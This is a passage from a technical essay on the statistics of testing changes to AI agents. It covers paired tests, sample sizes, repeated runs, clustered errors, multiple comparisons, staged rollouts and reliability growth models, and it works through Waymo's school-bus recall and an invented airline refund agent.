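The formula for z is inaccurate when few results have changed. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares two text classifiers, uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead when fewer than 20 results have changed. The exact test's p-values tend to be too high. If a change repairs nine tasks and breaks two, the exact p-value is 0.065. The mid-p variant counts only half the probability of results exactly as extreme as the observed one, which lowers the p-value to 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the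 test and preferred mid-p to the exact one. With very few tasks, every version has little power to detect an improvement. Cemri and colleagues' larger gain on ChatDev, five of 32 tasks, would have an exact p-value of 0.06 even if the redesign had broken no tasks.

### How many tasks a test needs

The engineer should choose the sample size before the test, based on the smallest improvement worth detecting, such as a fall in the failure rate from 8% to 7%. By convention, the test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real improvement of the chosen size.

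Let δ be the true difference and V the variance that each task contributes to the measured difference. With n tasks, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance deviation) is √(V/n). For the result to exceed 1.96 standard errors 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × V/δ².

If each version attempts different tasks, V is 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.1387, and the test needs about 10,900 tasks per version. If both versions attempt the same tasks, V is the share of tasks whose result changes, minus δ². If the change fixes 1.6% of tasks and breaks 0.6%, V is 0.0219 and the test needs about 1,700 tasks.

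Nobody knows before the test on what share of tasks the two versions' results will differ. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a medical paper, gives limits for this share. It can't be smaller than the difference between the two failure rates, and it reaches its upper limit if the versions fail independently. For failure rates of 8% and 7%, the limits are 1% and 13.9%, which correspond to tests of about 780 and 10,900 tasks. An engineer can narrow this range by running the first few hundred tasks and counting how many results differ, without looking at which version did better, and can then use the count to help set the size of the test.

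### Chance failures and repeated runs

The figure of 1,700 holds only if every changed result reflects a lasting change in the agent. Chance failures add changes in both directions. If the agent passes 4% of tasks only half the time, about half of those tasks will have different results in two runs of the same agent, which adds apparent repairs on 1% of all tasks and apparent breakages on another 1%. The difference between repairs and breakages stays the same on average, but it becomes harder to detect.

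Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variation:

V = ω² + σ²_old/K + σ²_new/K.

Here ω² measures how much the versions' true success rates differ from task to task, and K is the number of runs per task. Each σ² is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks, where p is that version's success rate on a task. For the refund agent, ω² is 0.0219 and each σ² is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. Repeated runs shrink only the last two terms:

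| Design of the test | Tasks | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each version | 10,900 per version | 10,900 |
| Same tasks, if there were no chance failures | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Same tasks, one run each | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Same tasks, two runs each | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Same tasks, five runs each | 2,000 | 10,200 |

Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks a test needs but increases the total number of runs. An airline with a long log of requests should usually add new tasks rather than repeat runs. Repeated runs make more sense when tasks are scarce, or when a clerk has to work out the right answer to each one.

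Repeated runs can help much more on ordinary benchmarks, where the number of tasks is fixed and results depend more on chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between runs usually exceeded variation between tasks. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, the difference between two typical models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that both models attempted the same tasks. Comparing the models task by task lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

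In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs. They ran combinations of three models and two harnesses ten times each, at two temperature settings, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One agent solved 31.4% of the problems on average, but its individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Across all combinations, including those at temperature zero, the gap between the best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each version, and a one-point improvement about 36.

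Those numbers apply to the 500 tasks in the benchmark. Even a thousand runs of each version would show only which one is better at those tasks, and the other might do better on a different 500. An airline wants to know about requests it hasn't received yet, so it has to allow for the choice of tasks too. The amount of variation also differs between agents, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring it locally before calling a small difference an improvement.

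Engineers who run each task several times should not count each run as a separate task. Suppose a change repairs eight tasks and breaks three, which gives a p-value of about 0.13. If each task is run five times with the same result each time, counting runs gives 40 repairs and 15 breakages, and the p-value falls to 0.0008 even though no more tasks have changed. *AgentRewind* (2026), a study of how agents can recover during long tasks, avoids this by averaging each task's runs before comparing the versions.

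### Tasks that come in groups

When a storm cancels a flight, 50 passengers may send the refund agent almost the same request. If the agent misreads the rule for that flight, it will probably fail all of them, so the 50 requests contain much less information than 50 unrelated ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the variation between groups of related questions. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, and almost twice the ordinary one on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages.

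The correction can change the verdict on a fix. Let S be the number of repaired tasks in a group minus the number of newly broken ones. A simple clustered version of McNemar's test is

z = ΣS / √(ΣS²),

where the sums run over all groups. If every group contains one task, this is the ordinary test. But suppose the 32 repaired requests came from four cancelled flights with eight passengers each, and the 12 newly broken ones from three flights with four each. Then z is 20/√(4 × 64 + 3 × 16), or 1.15, instead of 3.0. Four flights got better and three got worse, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

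A study's design can also create groups. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) tests the same change in several agents working on the same software bugs. Because a bug that is easy for one agent may be easy for the others, the researchers add up each bug's results across agents and test the totals.

When planning a test, engineers can use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation between tasks in the same group. With ten tasks per group and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 2,000 tasks provide about as much information as 540 independent ones.

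Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into a template and generates variants by changing names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When Qiu instead drew ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals didn't widen to match, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

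Grouping mattered much less in SWE-bench Verified, where the groups are software projects. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Because ρ can differ between benchmarks, an engineer has to measure it for each one.

A test with very few groups can't provide this measurement. When all 40 tasks in a sample came from one project, intervals that Qiu calculated by resampling whole projects never contained the true score. Estimating ρ from earlier data and multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect produced intervals that contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time in the concentrated samples. An airline could estimate ρ from old test results, and should draw its requests from as many flights, routes and dates as possible.

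### Intervals for small tests

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The most familiar version is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that chance deviations follow a bell curve. This normal approximation works well when there are many failures and many successes, but it can be very inaccurate when there are few of either.

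Suppose the airline tests 50 requests from a new route and finds one failure. The estimated failure rate is 2%, and the normal approximation gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%. The negative part is impossible, and the upper end is too low. With no failures, the interval would shrink to a single point at zero, even though 50 requests can't show that the agent never fails.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For a measured rate p̂ in n tasks, with z = 1.96, its ends are

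[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For one failure in 50 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0.4% to 10.5%. A simple Bayesian method gives nearly the same answer. If all failure rates are assumed equally plausible before the test, the rate has a Beta(1 + failures, 1 + successes) distribution after it. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.5% to 10.4%.

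*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared these methods on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from that approximation contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results, was also unreliable, but the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated level. For small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups did well. When two models answered the same questions, all the non-Bayesian methods did badly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that includes the pairing, because it gives narrower intervals, but they say a simpler Bayesian model that ignores the pairing is also reasonable.

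Miller's formulas use the normal approximation, which works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, according to both papers. For a reliable agent, though, the approximation's accuracy depends more on the number of failures than on the number of tasks. If four of 2,000 refunds are seriously wrong, the normal approximation gives an interval of 0.00% to 0.40% for the failure rate, while the Wilson interval is 0.08% to 0.51%. Since the Wilson interval takes no extra work, the airline might as well use it whenever it estimates a single failure rate.

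### Gains that come from the testing

Even with a correct formula, an engineer who tries many fixes and reports the best can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose the engineer runs 20 useless new prompts on the same 2,000 tasks, 80 of which have an even chance of failing each time. On average, the luckiest prompt will show about 152 failures instead of the expected 160. If the 20 tests are independent, there is also a 40% chance that at least one prompt will appear significantly better.

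One remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

*GameEngineBench* (2026) shows how much correcting for multiple comparisons can matter. It compared 11 configurations of coding agents on 110 tasks, which makes 55 pairs. Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed at its "high" setting, while GPT-5.5 solved eight that Claude failed. The p-value for this pair was 0.024, but Holm's correction raised it to 0.48. The paper calls such pairs ties, though the result shows only that the evidence is too weak to separate them. An engineer who had planned that single comparison in advance could have accepted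 the original 0.024. This is a good reason to name the main comparison before the test and treat all the others as exploratory.

These corrections require a known number of comparisons, but counting comparisons doesn't account for edits that depend on earlier results. In practice, an engineer reads the failures, edits the prompt, tests it on the same tasks and edits it again. After a few weeks, the prompt may suit those 2,000 tasks better than it suits the airline's customers.

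To test whether a change reduced failures, the engineer sets aside a sample of fresh tasks that nobody uses during development. They try as many fixes as they like on other tasks, choose one, and run it and the old version once each on the sample. If the result leads to further edits, that sample becomes development material and the next version needs a new one.

Related tasks have to be kept together, either all in the sealed test set or all outside it. Qiu separated two sets of mathematics problems by template, but later found that most of the original questions in one set also appeared in the other at a different level of difficulty. The overlap hardly affected Qiu's main results, which concerned the spread of scores. It would matter more for a retrained refund agent, which might have learned the answer to a test request from a reworded copy in its training data.

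Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good can also make a useless change look like an improvement. If an engineer checks a useless change five times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the chance of a false result is about 14%. With ten checks, it is about 19%.

A sequential test lets the engineer check the results any number of times. Suppose the engineer hopes that eight of every 11 changed results will be repairs, as in the 1.6% and 0.6% example. If the change is useless, each changed result is equally likely to be a repair or a new failure. The engineer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by (8/11)/(1/2) = 16/11 for each repaired task and by (3/11)/(1/2) = 6/11 for each newly broken one. The average of 16/11 and 6/11 is 1, so a useless change leaves the expected score unchanged at each step. Because the score starts at 1 and never becomes negative,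 it then has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40.

The engineer can therefore check the score after every task and accept the change once it reaches 40. This limits the chance of accepting a change that doesn't help to 2.5%, the same as in the two-sided 5% test. Ten repairs without a breakage would be enough, and 32 repairs with 12 breakages give a score of about 112. If the change is as good as hoped and there are no chance failures, the test takes about 1,600 tasks on average. An individual test can take far longer, so the engineer should set a maximum number of tasks beforehand. If the score hasn't reached 40 by then, the test hasn't shown an improvement.

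Changing the grader along with the agent can create an apparent gain even without chance variation. Suppose the old grader catches 90% of failures and the new one catches 80%, with no false alarms from either. If both versions of the agent fail 8% of the time, the measured failure rate will fall from 7.2% to 6.4%. The remedy is to grade the saved outputs of both versions with the same grader, in random order and without showing which version produced each output.

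Even an unchanged grader may treat the versions differently. For example, if the new agent explains its decisions more confidently, a language model grader may approve more of its mistakes. People should check a random sample from each version and estimate the grader's error rates for each version.

Rules for discarding runs need the same care. *AgentRewind* excluded runs that ended in a connection error or a forced shutdown, which is reasonable if the test equipment was at fault. But a time-out on a customer's refund request is a failure for that customer, and if the new version causes more time-outs, discarding those runs would hide the added failures.

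### Fewer failures, but worse ones

In this invented comparison, the new version fails less often but costs more:

| Failures in 2,000 requests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, costing $20 each | 156 | 130 |
| Serious, costing $200 each | 4 | 10 |
| All failures | 160 | 140 |
| Total cost | $3,920 | $4,600 |

Rabanser and colleagues point out that safety-critical industries assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences. Aviation, for example, has a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, however many minor faults occur. The airline should likewise test serious failures separately and decide beforehand how large an increase in them it could accept. This limit is a no-worse margin, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority margin.

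Costs can help set the margin for how much a more expensive type of failure may increase. Removing one $20 failure per 100 requests saves an average of 20 cents per request. An increase of 0.1 percentage points in $200 failures would cancel that saving, so a wider margin could allow a change that loses money. For failures such as leaked passenger data, money may be the wrong measure, and the airline may want a much smaller margin.

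The airline should accept the new version only if the whole 95% interval for the increase lies below the margin. Finding no significant increase isn't enough, because a small test will usually miss a real increase. In the table, serious failures rose from four to ten. If no request failed seriously under both versions, the exact p-value is 0.18, so a careless engineer might report no significant change.

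*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of what agents should store in memory, set its pass criteria before seeing the results. A method had to reduce harmful outcomes by at least ten percentage points, with a p-value below 5%, and lower task accuracy by no more than three points. As stated, the accuracy criterion limits only the measured loss. A stricter rule would apply the limit to the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss, since a small test could easily measure a loss of two points when the true loss is four.

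When failures are rare, testing against a strict margin takes many tasks. If each version fails seriously on 0.2% of requests, independently of the other, V is about 0.004. Ruling out an increase of 0.1 percentage points with 80% power then takes about 31,000 tasks, even if the new version is as safe as the old one. If serious failures occur only in the 5% of requests that involve large refunds, the failure rate among those requests is 4% and the same margin becomes two percentage points, so about 1,500 of them are enough. This smaller test depends on knowing where serious failures can happen, and a change to the agent may cause them in other kinds of requests.

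### Releasing the new version in stages

A test sample can miss problems that appear only with real customers, who reply to what the agent says, try again after a refusal and learn how to get a refund. A staged release gives the new version a small share of real requests and increases that share if the results are good.

If the airline assigns customers to the versions at random, each stage is also an experiment. Comparing this month with last month is weaker, because a storm or a holiday can change the mix of requests. Letting customers choose the new version is also weaker, because those who volunteer may have simpler cases. The airline should keep each customer on the same version, because otherwise someone whom one version refuses could try the other.

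Before any customer depends on the new version, the airline can run it in the background. The old version handles each request, while the new one receives the same information and records what it would have done. This preserves the advantage of pairing without letting the new version make wrong payments. But the comparison becomes less realistic as a conversation continues, because the customer is responding only to the old version.

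Once the new version acts on requests, each request goes to only one version, so the test needs the larger, unpaired sample size. Detecting a fall from 8% to 7% takes about 10,900 requests per version if the airline splits them equally. If the new version gets only 10% of requests, it needs about 5,800 and the old one about 51,800. The smaller share exposes fewer customers to a bad version but raises the total from 21,800 requests to about 57,500. At that share, an airline with 200,000 requests a month would finish in nine days, while one with 2,000 a month would need more than two years and should rely mainly on paired tests.

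Even a small first stage can reveal a change that makes the system much worse. If the new version fails on one in ten of the requests that the old one would have handled, 50 such requests will include at least one of these failures more than 99% of the time. But the airline may not notice them if it relies on customers, because few complain about being paid too much, and their ratings can mislead, as users' ratings did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The airline should instead have people check a random sample of decisions from both groups without telling them which version made each one.

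The airline should set the rules for moving to the next stage or going back before any customer uses the new version. It will check the results every day, so the rules should use a sequential test for the overall failure rate. They should also set a separate limit for serious failures. The airline should monitor the clerks' workload too. If the new version hands over twice as many cases, the queue will delay customers in both groups, and comparing the groups won't show the harm.

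## Measuring improvement over many successive fixes

If developers change the refund agent every week, most of the changes will be so small that a paired test would need thousands of tasks to detect each one. A reliability growth model instead fits one curve to the whole history of failures and fixes, and the slope at the end of the curve estimates the current failure rate.

A system's average failure rate over its whole history is a poor estimate of its current rate because the average includes failures from faults that developers have since removed. Suppose a system fails 100 times in its first 10,000 hours of use and 50 times in the next 10,000, while developers keep fixing faults. The average is 7.5 failures per 1,000 hours, but the rate in the second half was only 5.0 and was probably still falling.

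### Three growth curves

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) describes the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972 as one of the first such models. In the model, a program starts with F faults, which cause failures independently and at the same constant rate φ. Developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and they never add a new one. After i − 1 fixes, the failure rate is φ(F − i + 1), so every fix lowers it by the same amount, φ. If the refund agent has 20 faults and each spoils one request in 1,000, the failure rate is 2% at first and 1.5% after five fixes.

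The Goel–Okumoto model makes nearly the same assumptions, but F is now the expected number of faults, and the number of failures varies by chance around its expected value. If N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, then

N(t) = F(1 − e^(−φt)), and the failure rate is φ(F − N(t)).

The power-law model doesn't count faults. In the 1960s, James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the cumulative failures of machines under development against their operating time. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line. Larry Crow, of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later turned this pattern into a statistical model, now known as Crow-AMSAA. Its curve is

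N(t) = λt^β.

A system improves if β is below 1, stays the same if β is 1 and gets worse if β is above 1. In the example, doubling the operating time from 10,000 to 20,000 hours multiplied the failures by 1.5, so 2^β = 1.5 and β is about 0.585. The present failure rate is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1), which equals β × N(t)/t, or β times the average rate. Here that is 0.585 × 7.5, or about 4.4 failures per 1,000 hours.

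Using the whole history makes the estimate more precise. If the exact times of all 150 failures give the same β, the 95% confidence interval for the present rate is about 3.5 to 5.5 per 1,000 hours, compared with 3.6 to 6.4 from the last 10,000 hours alone. However, the narrower interval is right only if the failures follow the assumed curve. The Goel–Okumoto model fits the same two totals exactly, with 200 initial faults and half of the remaining faults disappearing every 10,000 hours, but it gives a present rate of 3.5 per 1,000 hours.

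### Where trained models break the assumptions

A fix to the harness often removes the fault. For example, adding the import missing from Princeton's harness would end every failure caused by its absence. Retraining, however, may cover only the cases that engineers studied, as happened when Chen and colleagues' agents trained a model against one benchmark for prompt injection. A reliability growth model that counts such a partial fix as a removed fault will overestimate reliability.

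The Jelinski–Moranda model will also be too optimistic if some faults cause far more failures than others, as in Adams's study of IBM software. The model assumes that every fix helps equally, but the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so early fixes help more than later ones.

Retraining can also break tasks that used to succeed, which limits how far repeated fixes can reduce failures. Suppose developers add two faults a month and remove each fault after its first failure. The number of faults will settle at the level where developers remove them as fast as they add them. Since each failure leads to the removal of one fault, the system will then fail about twice a month until developers make more careful changes that add fewer faults.

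Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, found a similar problem in machine-learning services with billions of users. Yim examined seven years of outages of medium or greater severity. Simple one-parameter curves fitted them poorly, partly because developers were constantly adding and removing faults. Outages became much rarer after about 40 months, but they also increased during some periods. Yim classified 18.6% of outages in the last three years under experiments and 9.0% under migrations, both of which involve changing the service, and only 2.9% under machine learning.

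Yim therefore turned to general forecasting methods. The best method for a particular type of cause predicted outages of that type over a year with errors below 6%. Such a forecast can help a company plan staffing, but it extends past patterns without showing which fixes worked.

Growth models also assume that use stays the same. If the number of refund requests doubles, failures per month will double even if the agent hasn't changed. Musa's model avoids this by measuring the processing time a program has used instead of calendar time. Hong and colleagues suggest miles for cars and the number of calls for an algorithm. For the refund agent, the obvious unit is the number of requests. This corrects for changes in the amount of use but not in the mix of requests.

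A conventional program has a limited amount of code, so it's plausible to assume that it has a finite number of faults. For a language model, it's unclear what would count as one fault, since a single weakness can cause failures on countless differently worded requests. The power law doesn't require a total number of faults, so it may suit a language model better. But it still assumes smooth progress, and an airline that switches to a new base model replaces most of the system at once, so the old curve can't show how often the new model will fail.

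### Models that relax the assumptions

Goel and Okumoto also proposed a version in which fixes sometimes fail. After i − 1 attempted fixes, the failure rate is φ[F − p(i − 1)], where p is the probability that a fix succeeds. With 20 faults and a p of 0.8, five attempts leave an expected 16 faults, compared with 15 if every fix worked. Setting p = 1 gives the Jelinski–Moranda model, so p must be the probability of success, although Yim calls it the probability of imperfect debugging.

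Other variants relax different assumptions. The Littlewood–Verrall model treats the failure rate after each fix as partly random, so a single fix can raise it even if the general trend is downwards. Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model allows later fixes to help less than earlier ones. The delayed S-shaped model includes the time developers need to diagnose a failure.

Bastani and Chen's approach is probably the most useful for trained models. They split the failure rate into a part that falls as developers remove faults and a part that stays constant. For the refund agent, the constant part might include chance failures and requests beyond the model's ability.

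The choice of curve matters most for forecasts. All three curves in this table fit the example's 100 and 150 failures exactly. For illustration, the last one assumes a failure rate with a constant part of 2 failures per 1,000 hours and a falling part that follows Goel and Okumoto's curve.

| Curve | Present rate per 1,000 hours | Failures expected in the next 20,000 hours | Rate per 1,000 hours after 100,000 hours |
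|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 4.4 | 75 | 2.2 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 3.5 | 38 | 0.01 |
| Falling part plus constant part | 3.8 | 55 | 2.0 |

The estimates of the present rate differ by about a quarter, but the forecasts for 100,000 hours differ by a factor of more than 100. An engineer can use a growth curve to judge how reliable a system is now, but should be very wary of using it to promise a date by which failures will be rare.

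Pai, Hong and colleagues, and Yim give no evidence that any growth curve fits the failures of a language-model agent. Pai's survey predates such agents, and the later papers are mainly about other kinds of AI. An airline could test a curve on its own records by fitting it to the first nine months of a year and comparing its forecast with the failures recorded in the last three.

### Disengagements of driverless cars

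Driverless cars have longer public records. California requires companies that test them on its roads to report disengagements, in which the software hands control to the test driver or the driver takes over. Researchers have treated each disengagement as a failure and measured time in miles. Hong and colleagues list eight studies of these records, from simple summaries to regressions and Bayesian estimates of how often disengagements occur, but still describe the analysis of AI reliability data as sparse.

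One of the eight, by Lv and colleagues, found that software problems were the most common cause of disengagements. This could help a company decide what to fix first, but it doesn't show whether the cars were becoming safer.

Even a curve that fitted the disengagements perfectly would be weak evidence of how dangerous the cars are. Careful drivers take over early, often when the car would have managed by itself, and inattentive drivers may miss real hazards. A company that told its drivers to be more careful could therefore report more disengagements and have fewer crashes. The records also mix harmless software restarts with takeovers that prevented collisions.

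The choice of roads can matter even more. Suppose a car has one disengagement per 10,000 miles on motorways and ten per 10,000 miles in cities. If its maker cuts city driving from 80% of miles to 20%, the overall rate falls from 8.2 to 2.8 per 10,000 miles. A growth model fitted to these rates would show rapid improvement even though nobody had changed the car.

Disengagements also stop being informative once the test driver leaves the car. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began an investigation after a Waymo driverless taxi drove around a stopped school bus near children who were getting off. According to NHTSA, the car had no safety operator, so nobody could take over.

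### Waymo's fix for stopped school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because the cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long included features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. A car using it could stop for a school bus, classify itself as being in the way, and drive on.

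The fault therefore came from an update, which the simplest growth models rule out. The repair wasn't instantaneous either. Waymo's first known case was on 22 September, and its engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating an increase in such events. The company started installing an urgent update on 5 November and finished on 17 November. The update stopped the software from prioritising moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. It also made other changes to how the cars behaved around school buses, so a fall in violations wouldn't show which change was responsible.

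The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) in Texas has cameras on its buses and reported the violations they recorded. Its counts make it possible to compare the periods before and after the update:

| Period | Violations in Austin |
|---|---|
| Start of the school year to 5 November 2025 | 14 |
| 5 to 17 November, while Waymo installed the update | 5 |
| 18 November 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 6 |

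In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD complained that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed its school buses 19 times, including five times after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. The latest of those five violations was nine days later, on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software, so these violations are weak evidence that the update failed.

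The later violations are better evidence. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo told the district on 17 November that it had fixed the problem, and that the 20th violation followed on 1 December. The bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's statement in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

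A preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), mentions another incident on 14 January and describes how the 12 January violation happened. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out.

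The recalled fault may have had nothing to do with that violation. Even if the update had removed the fault completely, the car would still have passed the bus, because the mistake came from the person who was meant to help it. Other causes may also have been present before the update. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the recalled fault, the last on 14 November, although Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then.

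In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Koopman writes that Waymo seems to have had two failed fixes for its cars passing school buses. The recall report describes only one, because the December recall formally covered the update Waymo had already installed in November. That update clearly didn't solve the problem, but it may still have removed the fault Waymo had found, so whether it failed depends on its purpose.

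### What so few violations can show

A simple test can compare the rates before and after a fix. Suppose there were x₁ events during a period T₁ before the fix and x₂ during a period T₂ after it. If the fix changed nothing, each of the x₁ + x₂ events had a probability of

T₂ / (T₁ + T₂)

of falling in the later period. As in the exact version of McNemar's test, coin-toss probabilities then give the p-value, but with this chance of heads.

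It's best to leave out the days when Waymo was installing the update, because both versions were in use. That leaves 14 violations in about 11 weeks before the installation and 6 in about 8.3 weeks after it, so the weekly rate fell from 1.3 to 0.7. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, we would expect about 8.6 of the 20 violations in the later period, with a 17% chance of six or fewer. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the weekly rate runs from a fall of 82% to a rise of 57%.

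The school calendar could explain even this apparent fall. The later period included Thanksgiving and the winter holidays, so it had only about five weeks of school, compared with 11 before the update. If the rate per school week had stayed the same, about six of the 20 violations would have occurred in the later period, which matches the actual count. The later period also ends on the day of a violation, which makes its rate look slightly too high. These counts can't show whether the update helped.

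Waiting longer wouldn't have solved the problem completely, because the number of violations before the fix would still have been small. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rates has a standard error of roughly √(1/x₁ + 1/x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of violations before and after the fix. With x₁ = 14, the standard error can't fall below 0.27, however much later data is collected. If the fix had halved the rate, a test with unlimited later data would still have missed the improvement about a quarter of the time.

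Regression to the mean can also make a fix look more effective than it is, because companies tend to act after a bad period. Waymo acted after it noticed an increase, some of which may have been due to chance.

The same effect weakens an Austin police official's comparison with human drivers. FOX 7 Austin quotes him as saying that about 98% of drivers who received one citation in the first semester didn't receive a second. Most of them probably wouldn't have passed another bus that semester anyway, so the figure doesn't show that they learned from the citation. Each driver also drives one car, while Waymo's software drives a whole fleet and has many more chances to repeat a mistake.

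In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. By mid-January, Austin had recorded fewer violations after the update than before, so NHTSA presumably also counted incidents from later months or other cities.

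Most of the incidents came after the update, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show that the rate stayed the same. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks of the school year, from mid-September to mid-November, while the 12 months after the update contained roughly 35 school weeks. Even if the update had cut the weekly rate by 70%, more incidents would have occurred after it than before.

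Waymo's reply contains stronger evidence of improvement. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the company says it has received no citations since March 2026, a period that includes about 20 school weeks. If its cars had kept receiving even an average of one citation every two school weeks, the chance of none in that period would be about 1 in 22,000. So something had probably changed by the spring, provided that Waymo's statement is complete and its cars encountered school buses as often as before.

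It's much less certain that the November update was responsible. Waymo had since worked with the district to collect data on school buses' light patterns, and it may have changed its software or its instructions to remote assistants. The violations in December and January suggest that the update wasn't enough by itself.

A better comparison would count encounters with stopped school buses instead of weeks. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's claim that its cars safely handle thousands of such encounters a week across the United States. That total can't be used with Austin's violations to calculate a failure rate because it includes other cities. In its December 2025 *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each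 incident and what had caused it. With the answers, it could calculate a failure rate per encounter for each version and separate the recalled fault from other causes.

Waymo could also replay recorded encounters in a simulator with the old and the new software. This paired test, like the one for the refund agent, would show whether the new version stays stopped where the old one drove on. The simulation would need to include the remote assistants' answers, or it would miss violations like the one on 12 January. The recall report mentions "successful validation" before the update but doesn't describe the tests.

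## Showing that failures are rare after a change

Waymo's school-bus violations were too few for a reliable comparison of the weeks before and after its update. A system's most serious failures may be so rare that none occur during a test, and testers then have to work out how much they can conclude from their absence.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the refund agent once leaked a passenger's data. The airline changed the harness and now wants to claim that the new version leaks data in fewer than one request in 10,000. It runs n tasks and finds no leak. If the tasks are independent and the true failure rate is p, a clean test has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

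(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The airline's claim therefore needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. The approximation works even for small tests. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) gives an exact lower limit of 97.05% for the success rate after 100 successes in 100 trials. The upper limit for the failure rate is therefore 2.95%, compared with 3% from the formula.

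If one failure occurs, supporting the same claim takes a much larger test. With 99 successes in 100 trials, the exact upper limit on the failure rate rises to 4.66%. In a large test of n tasks, the limit is about 4.7/n, so the airline would need about 47,000 tasks instead of 30,000.

An agent that is reliable enough can easily fail the test by chance. If the new version leaks data once in 20,000 requests, its leak rate is well within the airline's claim, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a leak. To have an 80% chance, it would have to leak no more than once in about 134,000 requests. If the grader catches only 90% of leaks, the limit becomes 3/(0.9n), and supporting the claim takes about 33,000 tasks.

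### Rates too low to test

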